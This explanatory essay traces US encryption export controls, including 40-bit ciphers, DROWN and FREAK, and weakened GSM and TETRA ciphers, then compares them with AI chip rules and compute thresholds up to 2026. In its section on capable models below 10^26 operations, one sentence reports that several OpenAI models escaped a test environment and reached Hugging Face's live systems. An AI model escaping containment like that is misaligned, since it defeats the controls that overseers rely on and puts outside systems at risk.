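DROWN, an attack published in March 2016, exploited 40-bit ciphers. It worked against up-to-date browsers and websites if the website's private key was also in use on any server, such as an old mail server, that still accepted SSLv2, a predecessor of TLS from the 1990s. The attacker recorded several hundred modern connections, altered the encrypted secrets used to set them up, and sent the results to the old server in about 40,000 attempts. The server's replies depended on whether each altered secret decrypted to a valid form. A 40-bit cipher concealed whether it had, but the attacker could find out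 by trying every key. With enough replies, the attacker could decrypt about one recorded connection in 900. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) did the computing in eight hours on rented machines for $440.

| Attack | What the export rules had weakened | Vulnerable servers with trusted certificates | Vulnerable sites among the top million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | RSA keys, to 512 bits | 36.7% | 9.6% |
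| Logjam, May 2015 | Diffie–Hellman primes, to 512 bits | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, March 2016 | Message ciphers, to 40 bits | 22% | 25% |

These are counts of exposed servers, not victims. The DROWN researchers had no reason to believe anyone had used their attack before they published it. Careless programming and neglected servers were also to blame, and FREAK would have failed against a browser without the bug. Still, all three attacks needed a weak option that the export rules had created. Adrian and colleagues point out that 512-bit primes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, but two decades of better computers and methods put them within reach of many others. The extra code for the weak options also complicated the standard and left more room for mistakes.

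Removing the weak options was fairly easy once people knew of the danger. After DROWN, David Adrian told Threatpost that about one percent of servers still supported export-grade Diffie–Hellman. Old SSLv2 software was harder to track down, since it might be on a different machine in another country.

### The value of the delay

Researchers can estimate some costs of the controls by counting vulnerable servers, but the benefits were intelligence, which the government has kept secret. The National Research Council committee members who had security clearances decided that classified details were not essential to the general policy debate. That is reasonable, but it leaves the public with no figure for the benefits to compare with the costs.

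The length of the delay is easier to estimate, at least for one product. By February 1996 Netscape was selling Americans a browser with 128-bit encryption, and the government did not generally allow such exports until January 2000. An ordinary user abroad therefore waited nearly four years, though some bank customers waited less than that and PGP users did not have to wait. How much more traffic people would have encrypted in those years without the controls is unknown, because there was no country with a comparable software industry but no export controls to compare the United States with.

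The NSA also had other ways to read encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that it could decrypt some traffic on virtual private networks, which companies use to connect their offices securely over the internet. Adrian and colleagues found that this was consistent with the agency having broken a widely shared 1,024-bit prime, but they could not rule out other methods. The delay may have given the agency time to develop such techniques, or it may have mattered less because the agency would have developed them anyway.

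## Weak encryption in developing countries

In developing countries, most people and companies that used American software had weak encryption until January 2000, a year and a half longer than the banks Washington trusted. Some phone and radio users had weak encryption for much longer because engineers had built weak ciphers into the equipment to meet export rules, and some radios kept those ciphers for about 25 years. The published export rules show who could buy what, but there are far fewer records of what banks, ministries and phone networks in poorer countries actually used.

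### The country lists

On July 7, 1998, the US Commerce Department announced that banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries could buy encryption of any strength without a licence. According to Galexia's *US Developments in Encryption Export Control* (1998), this affected almost 70 percent of the world's financial institutions. One of the 45 countries was the United States itself. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), the rule that put the policy into force that September, names the other 44:

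| Region | Countries and territories on the 1998 list |
|---|---|
| Western Europe | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Monaco, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| Central and eastern Europe, and Turkey | Croatia, Hungary, Poland, Turkey |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore |
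| Canada and the Caribbean | Anguilla, Antigua, Aruba, Bahamas, Barbados, Canada, Dominica, St Kitts and Nevis, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Trinidad and Tobago |
| South America | Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, Uruguay |
| Africa | Kenya, Seychelles |

The list left out China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea and every Arab country. Officials from five departments drew it up. One of their main criteria was whether a country took an active part in laws and treaties against money laundering, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls On Computer Encryption Technology* (1998). This helps explain why the list included Anguilla, a small British territory and tax haven, but not India.

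In *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, inferred that the United States had used agreements of this kind to gain access to readable text in the listed countries. EPIC gave no direct evidence, but American officials told RFE/RL that they thought the exemption was fairly safe because banks had a good record of working with the police.

A bank outside the list could still get strong encryption. After one review, software that could only handle financial transactions needed no licence, except in the seven countries that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. Sellers of general-purpose products had to apply for a licence, and the Bureau promised to look favourably on their applications. A Swiss bank could therefore use such a product in its Prague branch without applying, while a company selling the same product to a Czech bank needed a licence. William Reinsch,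 who was in charge of export administration, told Congress that his department had received more than 1,000 licence applications in eight months and rejected none. Being off the list therefore probably meant paperwork and delay more than refusal. Sellers may not have thought the paperwork worthwhile for a small bank in a small market.

The list mattered more from December 31, 1998, when the government extended the exemption to health organisations, insurers and online merchants in the same countries. A hospital in Brazil could then buy better protection for its patients' records than a hospital in Mexico, which was not on the list. In unlisted countries, these buyers could freely get only 56-bit products, which EFF's machine had already shown to be breakable, and officials considered anything stronger case by case.

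Officials also ranked the countries on the list, a method the US government used again for AI chips in January 2025. FindLaw lists 20 of them in a lower group, including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Poland and Turkey. Companies headquartered in the upper group could get approval to send "recoverable" products, which allowed someone other than the user to unlock messages, to their subsidiaries almost anywhere. The policy did not extend this to companies from the lower group.

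The January 2000 rule abolished the list, since private buyers nearly everywhere could get encryption of any strength. Six months later a shorter list replaced it. Under the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000), buyers in 23 countries could receive any encryption product without a licence. These were the EU's fifteen members plus Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland.

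The main benefit went to governments. A supplier could now sell a high-end router to a ministry in Poland without a licence, but still needed one to sell it to a ministry in Kenya. Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and Turkey were on the 1998 list but not on this one, which included no country in Africa or Latin America. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000) said, however, that officials might look favourably on government purchases for civil uses.

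Embargoed countries gained almost nothing from any of these changes. In January 2000 the embargoes covered the seven countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, Serbia, and Taliban-held parts of Afghanistan. Iraq, Libya and Sudan have since left that list. American companies still need a licence to sell commercial encryption, such as network equipment or paid security software, to places under embargo. People there can download openly published source code and many free apps, which fall outside the export regulations, but separate financial sanctions may still stop American companies from serving them.

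### Who could build their own

The National Research Council argued that the controls weighed most on buyers who could not build their own encryption, and it expected "First World governments" to build their own more often than "Third World governments". Knowledge of good ciphers had spread around the world, so in principle anyone could build encryption. But turning that knowledge into a product that people could use safely was hard, and most buyers went to an established company instead.

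A large European state could therefore ignore the 40-bit rule, but a small finance ministry had to choose between an American product with a short key and a foreign one of unknown quality, such as an Israeli program with a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. No acceptable certification service existed to warn buyers about such faults.

The Council based its argument on governments' resources and incentives and did not list what each government had built. Wealth was also an imperfect guide to a government's ability in encryption, since China was much poorer than Switzerland but had many government scientists working on it.

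Software piracy weakened the rule too. Once a strong American program was abroad, people could copy it any number of times, and the Council noted that the governments Washington most wanted to spy on were the least likely to respect copyright. Users of mobile phones and radios could not get strong encryption this way, because the manufacturer or the network had already chosen the cipher.

### Weak ciphers in mobile phones

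The best evidence of lasting harm comes from three European ciphers, each with a much longer key on paper than in practice:

| Cipher | What it protected | Key length on paper | Effective strength | Publicly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/2 | Mobile phone calls | 64 bits | About 40 bits | 1999 to 2003 |
| GEA-1 | Mobile data | 64 bits | 40 bits | 2021 |
| TEA1 | Police, military and industrial radio | 80 bits | 32 bits | 2023 |

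A5/2 was an encryption algorithm in GSM, the standard for second-generation (2G) mobile phones. GSM encrypts a call only over the air between the phone and the nearest mast. The standard algorithm, A5/1, uses a 64-bit key and a counter to generate a stream of seemingly random bits that hides the conversation. Engineers made A5/2 as a weaker version for export, with an effective key of about 40 bits, according to *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017). An eavesdropper therefore had about 17 million times fewer possibilities to consider than a full 64-bit key would allow.

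The designers kept both ciphers, A5/1 and A5/2, secret. *Eavesdropping on GSM* (2011) cites the two publications that ended any protection this secrecy gave. In 1999 Marc Briceno, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner published working code for both ciphers. In 2003 Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller showed how to break GSM encryption almost instantly from the encrypted call alone.

It is hard to find out which countries used A5/2. *Architectural Pattern of Health Care System Using GSM Networks* (2013) gives the usual account, that Europe and the United States used A5/1 while other countries used A5/2, but only in passing and without naming the other countries. Networks could support more than one cipher, so this rough regional division is weak evidence of which cipher a particular operator used. Subscribers could not tell which cipher protected their calls, because the network chose it.

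In February 2008 the American company Pico Computing announced that it could break A5/1 and planned to sell equipment for doing so. People on A5/2 networks were therefore worse off for some years, but after that anyone who relied on GSM encryption was at risk.

The GEA-1 cipher protected data on 2G networks, such as email and web pages. Engineers designed it in 1998 for the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which sets technical standards for phones and radios. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Stennes, Rotella and colleagues, June 2021) was the first public analysis of the cipher, and used a copy from an anonymous source. GEA-1 turns its key into three parts, two of which are almost identical, and this reduces the work of an attack from about 2⁶⁴ steps to about 2⁴⁰.

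The team tested whether the weakness in GEA-1 could be an accident by generating similar designs at random. A million attempts produced nothing nearly as weak. Christof Beierle, one of the researchers, compared the odds of its arising by chance to getting six correct numbers in the German lottery twice in a row, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021). ETSI's spokesperson then admitted to reporters that "we followed export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1", according to XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*.

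GEA-1 mattered most in the early years of mobile internet, when most websites did not encrypt their pages and the phone network's cipher was often the only protection. Today most data travels over newer networks with a second layer of encryption, so the researchers saw no serious threat. Manufacturers should have removed GEA-1 from phones by 2013, but the researchers still found it in current Android phones and iPhones in 2021.

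GEA-1 is better evidence about export rules in general than about developing countries, because phones everywhere included it and each operator decided whether to use it. Its successor, GEA-2, was hardly more secure, although researchers found no sign that anyone had weakened it on purpose. Export rules were therefore only one cause of weak mobile encryption.

### Weak ciphers in police radios

TEA1 offers a clearer view of who got what, because its designers divided customers into groups. It belongs to TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) reports that TETRA had reached 114 countries by 2009. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, set out the official uses of its four ciphers:

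| Cipher | Approved for |
|---|---|
| TEA1 | General use anywhere |
| TEA2 | Emergency services in Europe |
| TEA3 | Emergency services outside Europe |
| TEA4 | General use, though few customers adopted it |

Police forces outside Europe could have TEA3 only if the supplier got an export licence. In Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, said that governments had refused to let some western European companies sell TEA3 abroad, so those companies had to supply TEA1 instead. According to Hackaday, states that exporters considered friendly, such as Mexico and India, could have TEA3, while others, such as Iran, got TEA1. A country's diplomatic standing therefore mattered more than its income.

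TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits before encrypting. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, about 281 trillion times fewer than 80 bits would give. According to Crypto Museum, the Dutch company Philips Crypto developed the cipher in 1996 and 1997, and one of the developers described the reduction as mandatory for export approval. Murgatroyd confirmed that the cipher "wouldn't be exportable" with a full 80 bits of strength.

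Customers generally did not know how weak the encryption was. Manufacturers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the ciphers, and they sold the product as having an 80-bit key. Murgatroyd thought buyers should have inferred from the existence of several ciphers that some were stronger than others, but he accepted Zetter's point that a salesman was unlikely to mention a cipher the customer could not have. Meijer and colleagues argue that hostile states probably had the specification anyway, so the secrecy mainly kept users from learning of the weakness. American officials seem to have known early on. A leaked diplomatic cable from 2006 about Italian TETRA radios for Iran described their encryption as "less than 40-bits".

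Murgatroyd also suggested that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, but with the $400 chip that Blaze and colleagues described in 1996, someone who knew the design would have found a 32-bit key in a little over a minute on average. In 2023 the researchers did it in under a minute on an ordinary laptop.

ETSI denied that TEA1 had a backdoor, arguing that export regulations "determine the strength of the encryption". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied that this was the definition of a backdoor (Schneier, in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*). Whether the weakness counts as a backdoor matters less to a police force relying on the radios than not being told to buy extra protection. Britain's emergency services used TEA2 and added a second layer of encryption. Zetter pointed out that railways and power companies often lacked the money for a second layer, and the rules barred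 them from TEA2 even in Europe.

ETSI introduced three replacement ciphers in 2022 and made them public in 2024, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*. They don't protect an old radio until someone updates or replaces it. A force that received TEA1 in the late 1990s and could not afford new equipment had weak encryption for at least 25 years, long after the United States had stopped objecting to 128-bit browsers.

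### South Africa and South Korea

Countries that could not buy strong encryption from the United States could try to make their own. EPIC warned that local programs would work badly with foreign ones and might be less secure because fewer experts examined them. Small markets also gave companies little reason to invest. South Africa and South Korea, both missing from the 1998 list, had very different experiences.

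Mark Shuttleworth founded Thawte in South Africa in 1995. American export rules did not bind the company, so it could sell a web server with full-strength encryption to customers who could get only weak encryption from American firms. Thawte then concentrated on website certificates and became one of the world's largest suppliers. In December 1999, VeriSign, its main American competitor, agreed to buy it for about $575 million.

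Thawte could strengthen only the website's end of a connection, so a visitor with an ordinary export browser still had 40-bit encryption. Thawte also needed Netscape and Microsoft to include it among the certificate suppliers that their browsers trusted. A skilled company outside the United States could make money from the controls, but it could not remove their effect on ordinary users.

In the late 1990s South Korea's information security agency developed SEED, a cipher with a 128-bit key. Foreign browsers did not include SEED, so banks and shops asked customers to install an add-on. Most of these add-ons used ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows. Korean rules also required customers to prove their identity with national digital certificates, which relied on the same kind of software.

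Koreans got strong encryption for online banking before Americans could freely export it, but then found it hard to leave the system that provided it. From 2000, standard browsers could provide 128-bit encryption without add-ons, but by then the banks, the rules and millions of customers depended on the Korean system. For years, people with other browsers or computers had trouble banking and shopping online. Customers also got used to approving software installations whenever a website asked, which criminals could exploit. The government began relaxing the requirements in 2014 and ended the special legal status of the system's certificates in December 2020. South Korea built the system because of American controls, but Korean regulators and banks were responsible for keeping it.

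South Korea had a capable state and a strong electronics industry, and it joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 1996. Its case fits the Research Council's expectation that governments with more resources would build their own encryption. A poorer country would have struggled to do so.

### Local laws, cost and skills

Some governments did not want their own citizens to have strong encryption. For its 1999 survey, EPIC wrote to the authorities of about 230 countries and territories. It found that most had no controls on using encryption, and named ten that did: Belarus, China, Israel, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, Tunisia, Venezuela and Vietnam. Many of the ten did not appear to enforce their rules. Together they had more than a quarter of the world's people, mostly in China. A Chinese company faced restrictions at home as well as abroad, so looser American rules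 alone might not have helped it much.

In most other developing countries, local law does not explain weak encryption. EPIC concluded that export controls were the most powerful obstacle to encryption, because they kept it out of common programs such as operating systems and email. That is plausible for software, but EPIC was campaigning against the controls, and its survey recorded laws rather than use of encryption. The survey also depended on governments' replies. EPIC rated Angola "unknown" after the country's embassy referred the question to a ministry that never answered the fax.

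Cost would have held back encryption even without any controls. Diffie and Landau note that a secure system requires heavy spending at the start but provides most of its benefit only once nearly everyone uses it. In 2000 encryption protected a tiny fraction of the world's communications, so a poor country with few trained engineers had little reason to adopt it early.

The cost of replacing old phone networks can keep weak encryption in use after export controls end. Some operators, including in the United States, have begun shutting down their 2G networks, but *A5/1 is in the Air* (2025) describes GSM as still widely relevant, particularly for older phones and places that newer networks do not reach. People there may still depend on A5/1, which is breakable even though it was never the export version. Their encryption is weak because operators have not replaced old equipment, although export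 controls do not stop them from doing so.

Strong phone encryption would also have done little for people whose phone company helped the government spy on them. GSM encrypts a call only between the phone and the mast, so the phone company can listen inside its network however strong the cipher is. EPIC cites a US State Department finding of widespread illegal or uncontrolled wiretapping in more than 90 countries, and says that state-owned phone companies in Honduras and Paraguay helped the security services monitor human rights advocates. Activists needed encryption they controlled themselves, and human rights groups in Guatemala, Ethiopia, Haiti and elsewhere were already using it to protect their files and messages despite the export controls.

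There is little evidence to separate these causes. One possible test is to compare banks in Kenya, which could buy general-purpose encryption without a licence under the 1998 list, with banks in neighbouring Tanzania, which could not. If Kenyan banks had adopted strong encryption much sooner, that would suggest the licence requirement mattered. If both had moved slowly, cost and skills would be more likely causes. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, and the difference in treatment lasted only about 16 months, perhaps too short a time for a bank to choose and install a new system.

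## 2022 to 2026: limits set by computing power

When American officials began to restrict AI exports in 2022, they had an advantage that their predecessors never had with encryption. Encryption needed no special hardware, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that someone has to ship.

### Why policy settled on chips

Officials can count chips, and few companies can make the advanced ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's in Taiwan, relying on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Developers also need so many chips for a large training run that the order is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 39,000 chips for thirty days if each chip did a thousand trillion operations a second without pause.

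The world's computing power is also concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, estimate that two countries, in practice the United States and China, account for about 90 percent of the computing power used for the leading models, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. American dominance of the market helped encryption controls work in 1950, but one of the two countries that dominate AI is China, the country Washington most wants to restrict.

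In October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the dual-use list, restricted exports to China of chips, the machines that make them, parts for those machines, and chip design software, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). BIS said that China was using AI to modernise its military and conduct surveillance.

The 2022 rule defined a restricted chip partly by its speed and partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and later the H800, which had slower connections and fell outside the definition. Software companies had likewise designed products right up to the 40-bit key limit. BIS rewrote the definition in October 2023 to cover both chips, but the Chinese company DeepSeek already had its supply of H800s and trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 of them.

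Chinese companies also bought chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and some rented time in foreign data centres. A renter uses the chip without importing it, so a rule on shipments to China did not cover rentals.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS tried to close these gaps with the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers. It also included what National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) called the first export controls on AI models themselves. BIS warned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also expected large benefits for health care and education if trusted organisations ran the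 models securely.

For models, the rule added an entry to the dual-use list, ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance.

Two exclusions kept the entry narrow. It did not cover published weights, because BIS judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also left out any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there was no reason to steal weights when better ones were free to download. This in effect made the control depend on foreign availability, which officials running the old munitions list had been free to ignore. The second exclusion would also have grown automatically whenever someone published a stronger model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the well-known open-weight models at the time,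 had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the control's computing threshold was then well above anything published.

BIS also claimed authority over closed weights trained abroad on chips that American rules covered, which meant nearly all advanced chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this and thought it unclear how foreign developers would learn that the rule applied to them.

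The rule sorted buyers into three tiers by the location of their headquarters or ultimate parent company, so a Chinese firm's German branch counted as Chinese.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted | Generally free to export |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Israel, India and Singapore | Allowed up to caps | Only if a company from the top tier sent them to a secure facility; otherwise officials would presume refusal |
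| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others, mostly under American arms embargoes | Officials would presume refusal | Officials would presume refusal |

BIS put Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, in the middle tier because it thought their governments had not yet adopted strong enough controls on chips and access to computing power.

The caps used a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training, scores about 15,800. In the middle tier, one company could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. For larger orders, officials would presume approval until licences for that country reached 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, and presume refusal after that. The limit for a whole country was therefore about 50,000 H100s,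 not many more than the 39,000 in the example above.

Data-centre companies could get around the country cap in two ways. A company based in a middle-tier country could apply for special status with its own quarterly allowance, which BIS set about a year behind the size of cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. The security conditions filled more than two pages of the Federal Register. A company from the top tier could get a general approval to build abroad. It could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

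None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for its "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and for offending dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his enforcement staff not to apply it. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) noted that the government also planned to publish a formal notice of the rescission and issue a replacement rule.

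The formal notice took eighteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on November 19, removed the text as part of a new rule on chips and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. No company had to apply for a licence for weights under ECCN 4E091, so the episode shows how officials designed such a control but not whether it would have worked.

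### Lines that trigger duties

Governments have also used compute thresholds to decide who must report and test, rather than who needs a licence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first American measure to use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, required companies to tell the government about training runs above it and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but state law still uses the threshold.

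| Measure | Line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework |
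| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | 10²⁶ | The owner needed a licence to export closed weights |

Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says California's law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. The state lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies some power to check them.

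A badly set threshold therefore does less immediate damage in these laws than in an export rule. If California's threshold is wrong, a company may write unnecessary reports or skip reports the public would have wanted, but it can still sell its product. Like the 40-bit rule, though, these laws set a fixed number for a technology that keeps changing.

### How fast the line goes out of date

A key of a given length became easier to break as computing got cheaper. Similarly, the ability a model can reach below a fixed compute threshold rises because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations.

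The computing needed to match an existing AI system was already falling before 2022. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the operations, a halving every 16 months. They calculated that hardware improving at its traditional rate would have gained only 11-fold over the same seven years.

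The pace has since risen a great deal. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency now improves about sixfold a year, which is faster than earlier estimates. They needed a way to compare models that had never taken the same tests, so they fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's ability and *D* is the difficulty of the test. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. On this scale GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in March 2023, rates 1.60. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model released sixteen months later, rates 1.66.

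At a sixfold yearly improvement, the arithmetic for a fixed line looks like this:

| Time since the line was set | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed to finish in thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 39,000 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 180 |

The number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability halves about every four and a half months. A compute threshold therefore becomes outdated almost four times as fast as a key-length limit did, falling as far behind in about nineteen months as the 40-bit limit did in six years.

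Chip controls have part of the same problem. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier company could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In January 2025, it would have needed almost two years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips at full speed. By January 2027, if the sixfold rate held, it could have trained an equally capable model on the same chips in about three weeks. Real clusters run well below full speed, so two months may be closer. Either way, the licence-free allowance would have stopped serving its purpose before the three-year country caps expired.

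The sixfold figure comes from a scale that reduces all of a model's abilities to one number, but models specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. A law aimed at hacking or biological weapons targets one skill, which may improve faster or slower than the average.

Some of the savings also appear only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design that uses only part of the model for each word is four times as efficient as the old design in a run of 10²⁵ operations but barely better in a run of 10²⁰. If many improvements behave this way, a developer with 1,100 chips gains less than the table implies. The lower rows are therefore the least certain. The top rows have better support,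 because developers have now described models that fell below the line.

### Capable models below 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He said many had used "considerably less". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of them had set new performance records. The figure includes the later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

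In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic's two largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. He guessed that Fable 5 had taken about three times that amount and that newer methods would reduce the computation needed for a similar model to 10²⁶. If he is right, the 10²⁶ threshold still covered the strongest models in 2026 but would soon stop covering equally capable ones.

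The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that relying on the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. If McCandlish is right, the threshold missed one of the events that such laws are meant to record.

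A compute threshold fails differently from the 40-bit limit. Faster computers made 40-bit products less secure for their buyers, whose complaints, passed on by companies, eventually helped to change the rule. Better training methods take nothing away from a model's users. Someone who uses a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations gets all of its ability, and the loss falls on the public, who may get no safety report. Nobody loses a sale because a threshold is too high, so a legislature is less likely to hear about the problem.

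A compute threshold is also harder to check than a limit on key length. Officials could test a program's key length, but they cannot tell from a finished model how much computing went into training it. Laboratories usually keep that figure secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders had estimated Anthropic's far too high. A state that enforces such a threshold depends on developers to report their computing honestly.

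### Lower the line or raise it

BIS expected to raise the Diffusion Rule's threshold over time, according to Gibson Dunn. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ in California as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, the level Europe already uses.

The two sides want thresholds to catch different things. A threshold meant to catch only the few leading developers has to rise as their budgets grow, or it will also catch everyone behind them. One meant to catch any model above a certain level of danger has to fall as methods improve, by a factor of ten about every fifteen months on Ho and colleagues' estimate. Encryption officials never faced this choice, because cheaper computing always pushed the right key length upwards.

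David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, has led the opposition to the lower figure. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted him as saying that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he argued that big laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) compared the proposed threshold with leading models, which it put at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times higher.

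Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. If most of Anthropic's models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than ten times below them. Sacks has a stronger case about the future, because a run of 10²⁵ operations in thirty days takes about 3,900 chips, which a well-funded start-up can rent today and many more companies will be able to afford in a few years. A revenue floor such as California's $500 million would exempt them, and McCandlish described the proposal as one for large developers. He also said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. An established company can still gain from rules that its smaller competitors find expensive, so Sacks's suspicion is reasonable even if his numbers are out of date.

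### A first filter and its alternatives

Compute thresholds can be defended even if compute is an imprecise measure of danger. As with a key-length limit, developers know in advance whether the rules apply to them, and a regulator can apply the same number to everyone without judging each model. Most AI models fall far below all of the thresholds, so their makers do not have to think about the law. Regulators can then inspect the few that remain more closely.

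A computing-power threshold works as a filter only if someone keeps adjusting it, and the newer laws provide for this better than the encryption rules did. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation and can add a model below it if the model's abilities warrant it, while a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is safe. California's technology department has to recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, though the legislature must still act on them. A yearly review would have been more than frequent enough in the 1990s, but at a sixfold annual improvement, a threshold is out of date by a factor of six at its first review.

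Some proposals would replace training compute with another measurement. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but objected that it doesn't reflect the second stage of training. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. A limit on loss could also push developers to do more second-stage training, which Kaplan thinks carries risks of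 its own.

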